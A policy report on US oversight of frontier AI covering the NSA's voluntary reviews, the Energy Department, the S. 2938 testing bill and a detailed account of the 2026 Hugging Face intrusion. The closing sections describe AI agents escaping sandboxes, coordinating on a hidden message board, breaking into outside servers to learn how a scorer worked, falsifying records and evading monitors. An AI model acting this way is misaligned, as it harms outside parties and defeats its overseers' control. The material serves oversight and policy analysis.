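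The government has not published a list of participants. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as taking part. But the White House announced no agreements after the August meeting, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the companies that attended may not have committed to anything. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies had joined (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). A company could therefore publicly support the framework without submitting anything, and the public would not find out.

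Developers of less advanced systems seem likely to be left out. Critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) worry that officials may be deciding in private which companies get a head start. A small developer that expects its next model to be much stronger also cannot look up the threshold or prepare for the review.

### What officials can learn, and what they miss

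Early testing mainly helps officials by giving them more time to respond. If a new model can find flaws in the software that hospitals use, testers may discover this before criminals can use the model, and the software's makers can start repairs. The same executive order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. Thirty days is a short time to repair a large system, but having that time is much better than learning of the problem on the day of release.

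Benchmarks of this kind measure what a model can do when a tester asks. The break-ins of 2026 raised the separate question of whether an agent will attack someone without being asked. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act. Older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake made along the way. A federal tester could know that a model is highly skilled at hacking and still know little about how it behaves during a long, ordinary task.

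Officials also learn little about how developers use their models internally. A developer need not report how many agents it runs, what access they have or how often its monitors intervene. The preference for testing nearly finished models leaves officials knowing even less. For example, the unreleased OpenAI prototype that took part in the Hugging Face intrusion was not yet a product awaiting review. CAISI has tested unreleased models, so its agreements can cover models at earlier stages of development, but the developer still chooses what to submit.

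The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September deals more directly with behaviour inside the companies. At a December 3 meeting, the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also announce by then how they plan to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Sanger reports in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (2026) that they also agreed to embed outside experts who could raise the alarm. These experts might see what federal testers miss. But the administration has not explained how it will check that the companies keep their promises.

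Officials cannot make a developer submit a model for testing, but the government can put pressure on companies in other ways. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in June 2026 the government restricted access to two new Claude models to US citizens. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. After seeing this, other developers may think it unwise to refuse a "voluntary" review. The Next Web argues that the secret thresholds and the 30-day preview amount to a de facto gate. Such pressure is a poor substitute for legal power. It may work best on companies that want government contracts, and a developer that gives in to it has no formal decision to challenge.

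### One agency as both standard-setter and judge

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists proposal by Mingyan Liu, objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The order does require the Treasury and CISA to share the work on the benchmark, and the director must consult other officials before deciding. But the director doesn't have to follow their advice, and they all belong to the same administration.

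If the benchmark is too hard, a dangerous model could fail it and escape review, while if it is too easy, a company might needlessly delay its release and expose a valuable model to more people. Almost nobody outside the government could show that the NSA had made either mistake.

The NSA also has its own interest in a model that is very good at hacking, because part of its intelligence work is breaking into computer systems. The order says access will be subject to restrictions on use, but those restrictions are in the unpublished framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agency may use a model for anything besides testing.

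Liu proposes having federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models. They already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and money but considers this manageable. The centres would be less independent of the government, because they work under Defense Department contracts and the NSA is part of that department. They would be more likely to catch a technical error than to resist a sponsor that wanted a particular answer.

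Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. A bank that gets a model early can use it to find and fix its own weaknesses before others have it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes strong demand for places in the programme and little understanding of how to get one. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use such powers against companies in conflict with the administration. The order creates no enforceable rights, so a company they passed over could not sue under it. Publishing the criteria would be an easy improvement, since they would not help an attacker use a model.

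### The case for secrecy, and the British example

Voluntary testing can begin quickly. The administration finished its framework about two months after Trump signed the order, while New York's law will take effect more than a year after the governor signed it. Officials can also change an agreement as models change, without going back to a legislature.

Developers may be more open with testers who cannot punish them. A company might hesitate to give an agency a model without safeguards if the results could lead directly to a fine. The company also gets outside help. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton told CNN that CAISI adds technical, scientific and national security expertise to the company's own testing. Voluntary testing works better with developers that want this help, since a developer with something to hide can decline.

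Secrecy also has a good technical justification. If the NSA published its benchmark, developers could train models on the questions, and scores would then be a worse measure of real ability. Detailed results could show criminals which model to use for a particular attack. Classified tests can also use software flaws that are known to the government but not to the public. Even Senator Budd, who wants CAISI to publish more, calls the NSA's cybersecurity expertise critical. None of these reasons justifies concealing the names of the participants or the number of models the government has reviewed.

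Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a government can publish useful results without revealing the tests. In late 2024 it and CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, published joint reports on how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 performed on hacking, biology and other tasks. In December 2025 the British institute published its findings from two years of testing, including that its staff had bypassed the safeguards of every system they tested.

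More recently, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, a finding quoted in Khanna's letter. In August, Kimi K3 escaped its test environment during third-party tests and reached the open internet. The assessment had not predicted the escape, but anyone planning to run the model could have read beforehand that its safeguards were weak.

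Sanger calls the British institute far larger and more powerful than CAISI. It is better funded, but it too has relied on developers' agreement to test their unreleased models. The United States could therefore match the institute's openness without giving any agency new powers over developers. Officials in both countries would still need a developer's consent to see a model the developer kept for its own use.

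## The Department of Energy as a monitor of AI development

A Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), would require anyone who builds a large enough model to take part in federal testing. The Department of Energy would run the programme, and companies that refused to take part would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

### Why an energy department

The Department of Energy is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons as well as its energy policy. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the stockpile, and three of its national laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and engineer the weapons. The laboratories have guarded sites, classified networks and staff with security clearances. The department also runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers, so it could test a large model without renting computers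 from the developer or one of its rivals.

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Department of Energy also controls who may see information about designing nuclear weapons. Such information is secret from the moment someone produces it, even at a private company. If a chatbot gives a plausible answer about how to build a nuclear bomb, the developer's staff cannot judge the answer without knowing classified facts, and the people who know those facts are not allowed to share them. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* gives the sensitivity of nuclear information as the reason the company turned to the NNSA for help.

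Nuclear expertise is less useful for other dangers. A warhead designer has no special insight into why a model deceives its monitors or breaks into a health agency's server. For those problems, the department mainly offers secure buildings and computing power, and would have to recruit or borrow many of the specialists.

### What the department does now

The NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether it could help people develop nuclear weapons. It later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The NNSA now leads the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the Department of Energy's *AI*, and the department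 coordinates assessments of chemical and biological threats across the government.

Anthropic, the NNSA and the national laboratories have also built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. It was right 96 percent of the time in preliminary tests. Even at that accuracy, most flags would be false alarms if worrying conversations are rare. If 10 of every 10,000 nuclear conversations were worrying, and the classifier were 96 percent accurate on both kinds, it would catch nine or ten of the worrying ones but also flag about 400 harmless ones, so someone would still have to review the flags. The department helped build the classifier, but Anthropic runs it on its own traffic.

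In April 2026 the department introduced the Mjölnir AI Testbed, which it developed with Lawrence Livermore. A utility that wants to use AI on its grid can upload a model, attack it and measure how easily someone could manipulate it or extract private data. It can also compare models on the same tests. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* lists grid operators, vendors, laboratories and research organizations among the other intended users. Users supply the models, so the testbed gives officials no way to examine one that its developer does not share.

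Another project, run with Sandia, tests AI in simulations of critical energy infrastructure, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure*. The government could learn from either project whether an AI tool is safe to connect to a power grid, but not what a developer's agents are doing inside the company.

The Genesis Mission combines the department's supercomputers, scientific data and AI to speed up research. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents it as a way for the United States to lead global competition in AI. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, puts its value at $5 billion and reports that the two New Mexico laboratories will lead 13 projects in areas such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission,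 quantum computing initiatives*, reports that the department awarded another $159 million to Genesis projects in October. The mission gives the laboratories more experience with AI, but it is a research programme with no power to inspect developers.

### What S. 2938 would require

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938 on September 29, 2025. They wanted Congress to have test results before it wrote permanent rules for advanced AI. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is short and leaves the Department of Energy to work out many of the details.

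**Which models and developers it covers.** The bill applies to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California's law. Unlike that law, the bill does not specify that later fine-tuning counts toward the total. Many of Anthropic's 2026 models would probably fall outside the bill. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of covered systems, but Congress would have to approve it by a joint resolution, which the president could veto.

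A covered developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. There is no minimum revenue, so a small company that substantially modified an open-weight model above the threshold would have the same duties as OpenAI. The definition also includes "taking steps to initiate a training run", so the duties can begin before the model exists. But the bill defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer could argue that its model does not qualify until training passes that point.

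**What they must hand over.** Every covered developer must take part in the programme and, when the Secretary asks, provide the materials and information needed to carry it out. These may include:

- the system's underlying code;
- the data used to train it;
- its weights;
- the interface or other software through which it runs;
- detailed information about its training, architecture and other aspects.

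This is far more than any state receives. California's officials read a developer's summary of its tests, whereas the Energy Department could obtain the weights and run the model itself. Its testers could repeat an experiment as often as they liked, without the developer seeing their questions. But the bill does not define participation or set a time limit for answering requests. It also has no rules for storing the weights, although anyone who stole a copy from the government would have the model too.

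**How the testing would work.** The department would have 90 days after the bill became law to set up the programme. It would offer standardized, classified tests to estimate how likely a model is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident", which means one of the following:

- loss of control;
- a risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group will turn the system into a weapon;
- a threat to critical infrastructure;
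- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets;
- scheming, which means deceiving the system's designers or operators;
- an attempt at any of these.

An event can qualify without injuring anyone, so the definition would include most of the break-ins that California's law misses. It is also too broad for counting incidents. Loss of control includes any behaviour contrary to the operator's instructions, so a chatbot that replied in French after being told to use English would technically qualify. This breadth does less harm in S. 2938 than it would in a reporting law, because the definition is mainly a guide to what testers should look for.

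The bill does not require developers to report incidents. If an AI agent broke into a government website, the Energy Department could demand information about the model, and probably the logs if it needed them for testing. But it would first have to learn of the break-in from someone else. The programme would therefore need a separate law requiring developers to report incidents.

Testers would have to use attacks at least as strong as those expected in the real world, with teams as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies. Where feasible, they would also arrange independent assessments and blind evaluations. The developer would receive a formal report on the risks and safety measures. Blumenthal said in a press release, quoted in FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, that the programme would also give the public the information it needed to avoid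 AI's pitfalls. However, the bill does not require the department to publish any results, and classification would keep many of them secret.

The bill bars anyone from deploying a covered system for use in interstate or foreign commerce unless they have met the duties to participate and provide information. It sets no safety criteria that a model must meet before release, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* describes it as a ban on release until a model meets such criteria. A developer that was participating and had answered every request could release its model before the tests finished, or after they showed that the model could help terrorists to design a pathogen.

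S. 2938 gives the Energy Department no power to reject a model because it is unsafe. Officials who learned of a danger from the results could still press the company to hold the model back, or look for another law that would let them act.

**Fines.** The bill would fine a developer at least $1 million, with no maximum, for each day it refused to participate, ignored a request or deployed a model while out of compliance. Thirty days of refusal would cost at least $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for a violation of SB 53. A company with annual revenue of $500 million that refused for a year would owe at least 73 percent of that revenue.

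The high minimum penalty could be harsh for minor violations, since a developer that missed one document in a large request might owe as much per day as one that refused to hand over its weights. The bill also does not name an official to bring cases or set out a procedure for challenging a request. Congress could fix both problems without weakening the penalty for outright refusal.

Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, based on the test results. If the department took the full 90 days to start the programme, it would have 270 days left to test models and write the plan. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and oversight structures, outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically, and suggest whether a permanent system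 needs a new office or agency.

The programme would separately develop options for dealing with superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. The programme must consider nationalization as one option. The Secretary would update the plan at least once a year, but none of its recommendations would take effect unless the government took further action.

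The programme would end seven years after the bill became law unless Congress renewed it. A developer that opposed the programme could hope to outlast it, but Congress would also have to decide whether the tests had been worth the effort.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the bill provides no new money. It also argues that compulsory disclosure with a penalty amounts to regulation in practice, and that the programme would inevitably become an active regulator. The argument about disclosure is fair, since a company facing a daily fine would regard the department as its regulator whatever the bill called it. The seven-year limit makes the prediction about the programme less certain. The lack of money seems a more immediate problem, because testers with a model's weights but too few staff would learn little from them.

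### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Its engineers use the model to write code and run experiments, and the company has no plans to release it. The table shows which duties would apply at each stage, including two later stages in case the company decides to release the model.

| What the company does | Must it participate and answer requests? | Does the bar on deployment apply? |
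|---|---|---|
| Prepares the training run | Yes, if it intends the model for use in interstate or foreign commerce | No |
| Lets its own engineers use the finished model | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| Gives a copy to a partner company | Yes | Yes |
| Releases the weights for anyone to download | Yes | Yes |

The bar does not apply in the first two rows because the bill defines "deploy" as providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". The company can therefore run thousands of copies internally without deploying the model. But it also faces the daily fine if it fails to provide required information, even if it has deployed nothing. If it refused the Secretary's request for the internal model's weights, it would owe at least $1 million a day.

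MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supports the bill but criticizes it for not requiring disclosure before training or internal use. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. The criticism is correct about automatic disclosure, since a developer doesn't have to tell the department that a new model exists. But the bill would let the Secretary ask about a model that no customer had used. The department could partly make up for the lack of automatic disclosure by asking every known developer each month for a list of models in training or internal use, though it would still miss developers it didn't know about.

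The phrase "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" could weaken this power. The company might argue that the bill did not apply because it built the model only for its own research. The government would probably answer that engineers in several states were using the model, or that the model was writing code for products sold nationwide. The second argument seems strong for a large developer, whose internal models usually contribute to something it sells. A model used only in safety experiments at one site would be a harder case. Congress could avoid the dispute by including internal use in the definition.

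Outside testing raises the opposite problem. SB 53 does not treat giving a model to evaluators as a release, but S. 2938 has no such exception, so sending a copy to an outside laboratory for a safety test could count as deployment. A company in full compliance could still send the copy, so this would matter little in practice unless the company was already in a dispute with the department.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders on September 16, 2026, calling for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026). They also wanted mandatory independent audits and enforceable safety standards set by the government. ARI had welcomed S. 2938 a year earlier, but the bill would not meet these demands. To cover internal deployment, Congress would have to change the definition of "deploy". The engineers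 in the example could then not start using the model until their company had complied. To meet the demand for safety standards, Congress would also have to specify which results would keep a model off the market.

### Energy, CAISI, the NSA or a new agency

Congress could give compulsory powers to the Energy Department, CAISI, the NSA or a new body. Each has a different weakness.

| | Energy Department | CAISI | NSA | New agency |
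|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Nuclear weapons and energy systems | Testing frontier models | Hacking and cybersecurity | Would have to recruit or borrow staff |
| Security | Classified laboratories and supercomputers | Can test in classified settings with other agencies | Highly secure | Would have to build or borrow facilities |
| Independence | Partner of AI developers in research | Close to industry and, increasingly, the White House | May want to use the models it tests | Depends on its design |
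| Power to demand a developer's models and records | None now; S. 2938 would create it | None | None under the June 2026 order | None until Congress acts |

CAISI has the most relevant experience. The Energy Department is better placed to judge nuclear risk, but CAISI can already consult the national laboratories through its cross-government task force. Congress could therefore use the department's nuclear experts without moving the whole programme there.

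CAISI's main difficulty is its small size. Its $10 million budget is 1/500 of the value put on the Genesis Mission. That comparison overstates the Energy Department's advantage, because Genesis pays for scientific research and S. 2938 would add no money for monitoring. The Great American AI Act draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 through 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. With that money, ten times its present budget, CAISI could hire many of the people it lacks.

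**Security.** The Energy Department's classified laboratories are a good place to keep the weights of a powerful model, and CAISI would have to rely on other agencies for equivalent facilities. But no government network is completely secure. In July 2025 hackers used a flaw in Microsoft SharePoint to get into a small number of the department's systems, including some at the NNSA. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), discussing the voluntary federal reviews, warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract malicious actors. Requiring developers to hand over weights would make those systems a more valuable target. The department could reduce the risk by testing most models on the developer's premises and taking a copy only when it needed one.

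**Independence.** The Energy Department would monitor some of its own partners. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are among the companies that signed agreements with it in December 2025 to support the Genesis Mission. The department also plans to work with private developers to build AI data centres on its land. An official who needed a company's models for a prominent research project might hesitate to fine the company or write an unfavourable report about it. The company might offer the department's laboratories generous terms in the hope of a lenient inspection.

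Congress has dealt with this problem before. The Energy Department's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics argued that promotion was getting in the way of safety, and in 1974 Congress split the commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, while the research and weapons work went to a body that became part of the Energy Department three years later. S. 2938 would again have one department both promote and monitor a powerful technology.

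The partnership also has advantages, since scientists who use frontier models every day may notice problems that an occasional inspector would miss. Congress could keep some of that benefit by putting the monitoring staff in a separate office with its own budget and a duty to report directly to Congress. The bill's requirement for independent assessments would also help, but it applies only "to the extent feasible".

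The NSA's conflict of interest comes from its intelligence work, and its reviews are hard for outsiders to follow. CBS News reports that Sam Altman called the government's review of OpenAI's Astra "productive", but neither the government nor OpenAI has to release the results. The Energy Department's weapons laboratories have the same legal form as the research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes as outside assessors, and could do that work too. But they are less detached from AI developers than some of those centres because they take part in the Genesis Mission.

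None of the existing bodies has a general legal right to see a developer's models. The Commerce Department has a different power, export controls. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the department imposed controls that forced Anthropic to remove public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Lawmakers from both parties questioned the controls' legal basis, and a legal technology company sued. The department withdrew the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

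Export controls can stop people from receiving a model, but they are a poor way to investigate one because they do not give CAISI a developer's training records and may never apply to a model that stays inside the company. S. 2938, by contrast, would let officials examine a model but would not let them block its release based on what they found.

**A new agency.** Congress could create an agency that has no research partnership or intelligence mission to protect, and give it both the right to inspect and the power to block a dangerous model. But the agency would need time to hire staff and build secure facilities, and it would compete for AI experts with companies that pay much more. MIRI sees the Energy Department programme as a foundation for permanent oversight, and under S. 2938 the Secretary would have to say whether a new agency is needed. Starting the programme at the Energy Department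 and moving it later would be quicker, but the department would then have to advise Congress impartially on whether to replace it.

The right to demand information matters more than which department holds it. With S. 2938's powers and enough money, CAISI could examine a reluctant developer's model and use a national laboratory for the classified work. Without those powers, developers could decline to cooperate with the Energy Department, as they can with CAISI now. Having CAISI run the programme and the Energy Department handle nuclear questions and secure storage would make the best use of their existing strengths. Congress would still need to protect CAISI from White House pressure.

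### The department's place in current policy

President Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary reviews of frontier models does not name the Energy Department, which could take part only as one of the "other agencies, as appropriate". The omission makes some sense because the reviews cover hacking, not nuclear weapons. But it leaves the department, which has some of the best facilities for classified testing, without a guaranteed role in the government's newest testing process.

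A presidential memorandum issued three days later did include the department. It told the Energy Secretary, along with defence and intelligence officials, to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI technology, according to the Congressional Research Service. That could involve joint testing and technical support. But the task is to protect companies from attackers, and it does not give the department a right to inspect their models.

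In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* names four officials at its head: the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. None of the six is from the Energy Department. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said it was still unclear whether the force's leader would have any authority to review advanced models.

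### The bill's prospects

The Senate sent S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a bill tracker, showed no further action as of June 2026. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican on the committee, became a cosponsor in March. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) said her support might be enough to get the committee to consider the bill, but that the AI industry's opposition could still stop it.

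Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote in September, after AI agents had broken into public websites and several AI researchers had warned of existential danger. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November elections, and Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

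Senate negotiators were meanwhile discussing a different plan, which would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, names Senator Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee's chairman, as one of the negotiators. His committee oversees the Commerce Department and also has S. 2938 before it, so he has little institutional reason to prefer the Energy Department. The plan would go further than S. 2938 in one respect, by setting a standard for how developers behave.

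In late September, Hawley outlined a further bill that would make companies liable when they recklessly design AI agents that cause harm, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. It would not replace the testing programme in S. 2938, which is meant to find dangers before harm occurs.

The draft Great American AI Act, which its sponsors later split into separate bills, gave the Energy Department a smaller role. The department would have set up a testbed with NIST and the National Science Foundation for public and private laboratories to evaluate AI systems together. It could improve testing methods and give small companies access to better equipment. But FedScoop describes it as a collaboration, which is closer to Mjölnir than to compulsory inspection. The Energy Department and NIST would also have led the country's work on international AI standards.

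S. 2938 will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first. If it expires, Hawley and Blumenthal would have to reintroduce it. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have a 56–44 majority in the new Senate, but most bills need 60 votes to pass. Trump has also suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI.

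## The Hugging Face intrusion: who knew what, and when

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no federal agency had the powers that S. 2938 would create. Most of what governments and the public know about the break-in comes from OpenAI, which released the information over several months.

The break-in began while OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on an internal research prototype did most of the hacking, and others running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability and put the agents in sandboxes that should have cut them off from the internet and from each other. The agents escaped through flaws in a software service that OpenAI hosted,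 then broke into Hugging Face's servers using publicly exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems.

Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many of them had tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack came from this group. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) described the agents as looking for the benchmark's solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found instead that they broke in mainly for clues about how the automated scorer worked. The agents could already produce the answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would reject an answer reached in the wrong way. OpenAI later reported that its version of the scorer made no such check, so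 the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

Two of these three investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

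### The timeline

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Officials | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May to July 7 | Staff had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet | No known warning | No known warning | Nothing |
| July 9–13, the attack | Held the records but had not recognized the attack | Detected an intruder around the end of the attack | No known warning | Nothing |
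| July 16 | Learned of the break-in by the next day | Knew that AI agents had broken in, but not whose | Law enforcement had Hugging Face's report | What Hugging Face announced |
| July 21 | Had linked its agents to the attack the day before | Had heard from OpenAI the day before | At least what OpenAI announced | That OpenAI's models were responsible |
| August 26 | Had reconstructed the attack and the warnings before it | Had published its own reconstruction | At least what OpenAI published | The missed warnings and the scale of the attack |
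| September 25 | Knew of dozens more incidents, including an escape on September 20 | Nothing new on record | California was investigating; the European Commission had a report on one incident | Many of the later incidents, including the September 20 escape |
| November 16 | Had told California of more than 80 losses of control | Nothing new on record | California knew the total but few details | The total, from California's lawsuit |

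### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI staff saw part of the problem about six weeks before the break-in. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, according to OpenAI's August 26 technical report.

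A week later the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service that hosted the board. The security team found that someone had taken administrator control of the service, and the team closed the flaws it knew about. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7, and by the next day the agents had built another board.

OpenAI says that the responders of June 27 had identified the board, but that the leaders who handled the crash did not know about the board or what it meant. The information therefore had not reached the people in charge when the tests restarted. OpenAI wrote in its public summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in its technical report that they "could have". The difference may matter in court, where the state has to show that OpenAI failed to act on what it knew.

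OpenAI also had chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes down as it works and might have caught the attack. They covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not these tests. OpenAI says the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is for the system it was running in August, after staff had studied the attack and made the monitors better at spotting similar behaviour, so the version available in July might have done worse.

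### Two investigations of the same attack

Hugging Face found the intruder in its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were there. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack run from start to finish by AI agents. The company had logged more than 17,000 of their actions and reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know which model the attacker had used. Commercial AI models had been little help with the investigation because their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack code, so staff instead ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that CAISI assessed the same month, on the company's own computers.

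The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company had yet connected the attack with OpenAI's tests.

On July 19 an alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research network. Agents had moved on from Hugging Face and gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's computers. The next day OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its own investigation had turned up the address of an OpenAI server. The companies compared records that day and established the link, and OpenAI's files explained why the address had appeared.

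The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims to have become aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, whereas OpenAI's report says its own alert came first. The two accounts are compatible on the main point, because the alert concerned OpenAI's network and staff needed Hugging Face's help to connect it with the earlier break-in. In both accounts, nine days passed between the agents' first commands on Hugging Face's servers and OpenAI's discovery that the agents were responsible.

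OpenAI announced its role on July 21. It called one of the models "pre-release", then said a week later that this was a research prototype it had never intended to release. The July 21 announcement did not mention the warnings in May and June. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Axios adds that the day before the announcement, OpenAI had described a separate incident in which a pre-release model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

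It is less clear what officials knew in July. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in September that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). His statement does not establish whether OpenAI told the state anything before it told the public. A coalition of 15 states also demanded more transparency from the company. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. In fact, the company had limited the prototype to a small number of its own researchers, and the error suggests that state officials were probably not well informed.

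### The limits of the independent report

OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, the same day as the report by METR and Redwood's staff. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, read from a collection of more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment. OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information, but the investigators wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

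They examined the agents' behaviour, mostly between July 7 and July 13. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's network and the company's own investigation. They also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. They could therefore confirm what the agents did to Hugging Face, but not what OpenAI's staff had noticed in May. The public depends on OpenAI and advisers it hired, including the security firm CrowdStrike, for that information.

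Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quotes two critics of the arrangement. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared it to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that groups like METR depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access and have to consider how much scrutiny they can apply without losing it. The report describes hundreds of agents joining an attack and falsifying some of their own records, so it does not look as if it was written to protect a relationship. The narrow scope is a more serious problem, because it left out the decisions that people at OpenAI were responsible for.

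### Later incidents

On July 28 OpenAI said it had found a few other cases in which models used exposed credentials to get into accounts on outside services, but nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. By late September it had acknowledged dozens more incidents, including cyberattacks that affected government websites in Australia and the United States, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). In some of the incidents, agents had leaked ChatGPT users' private images onto the internet.

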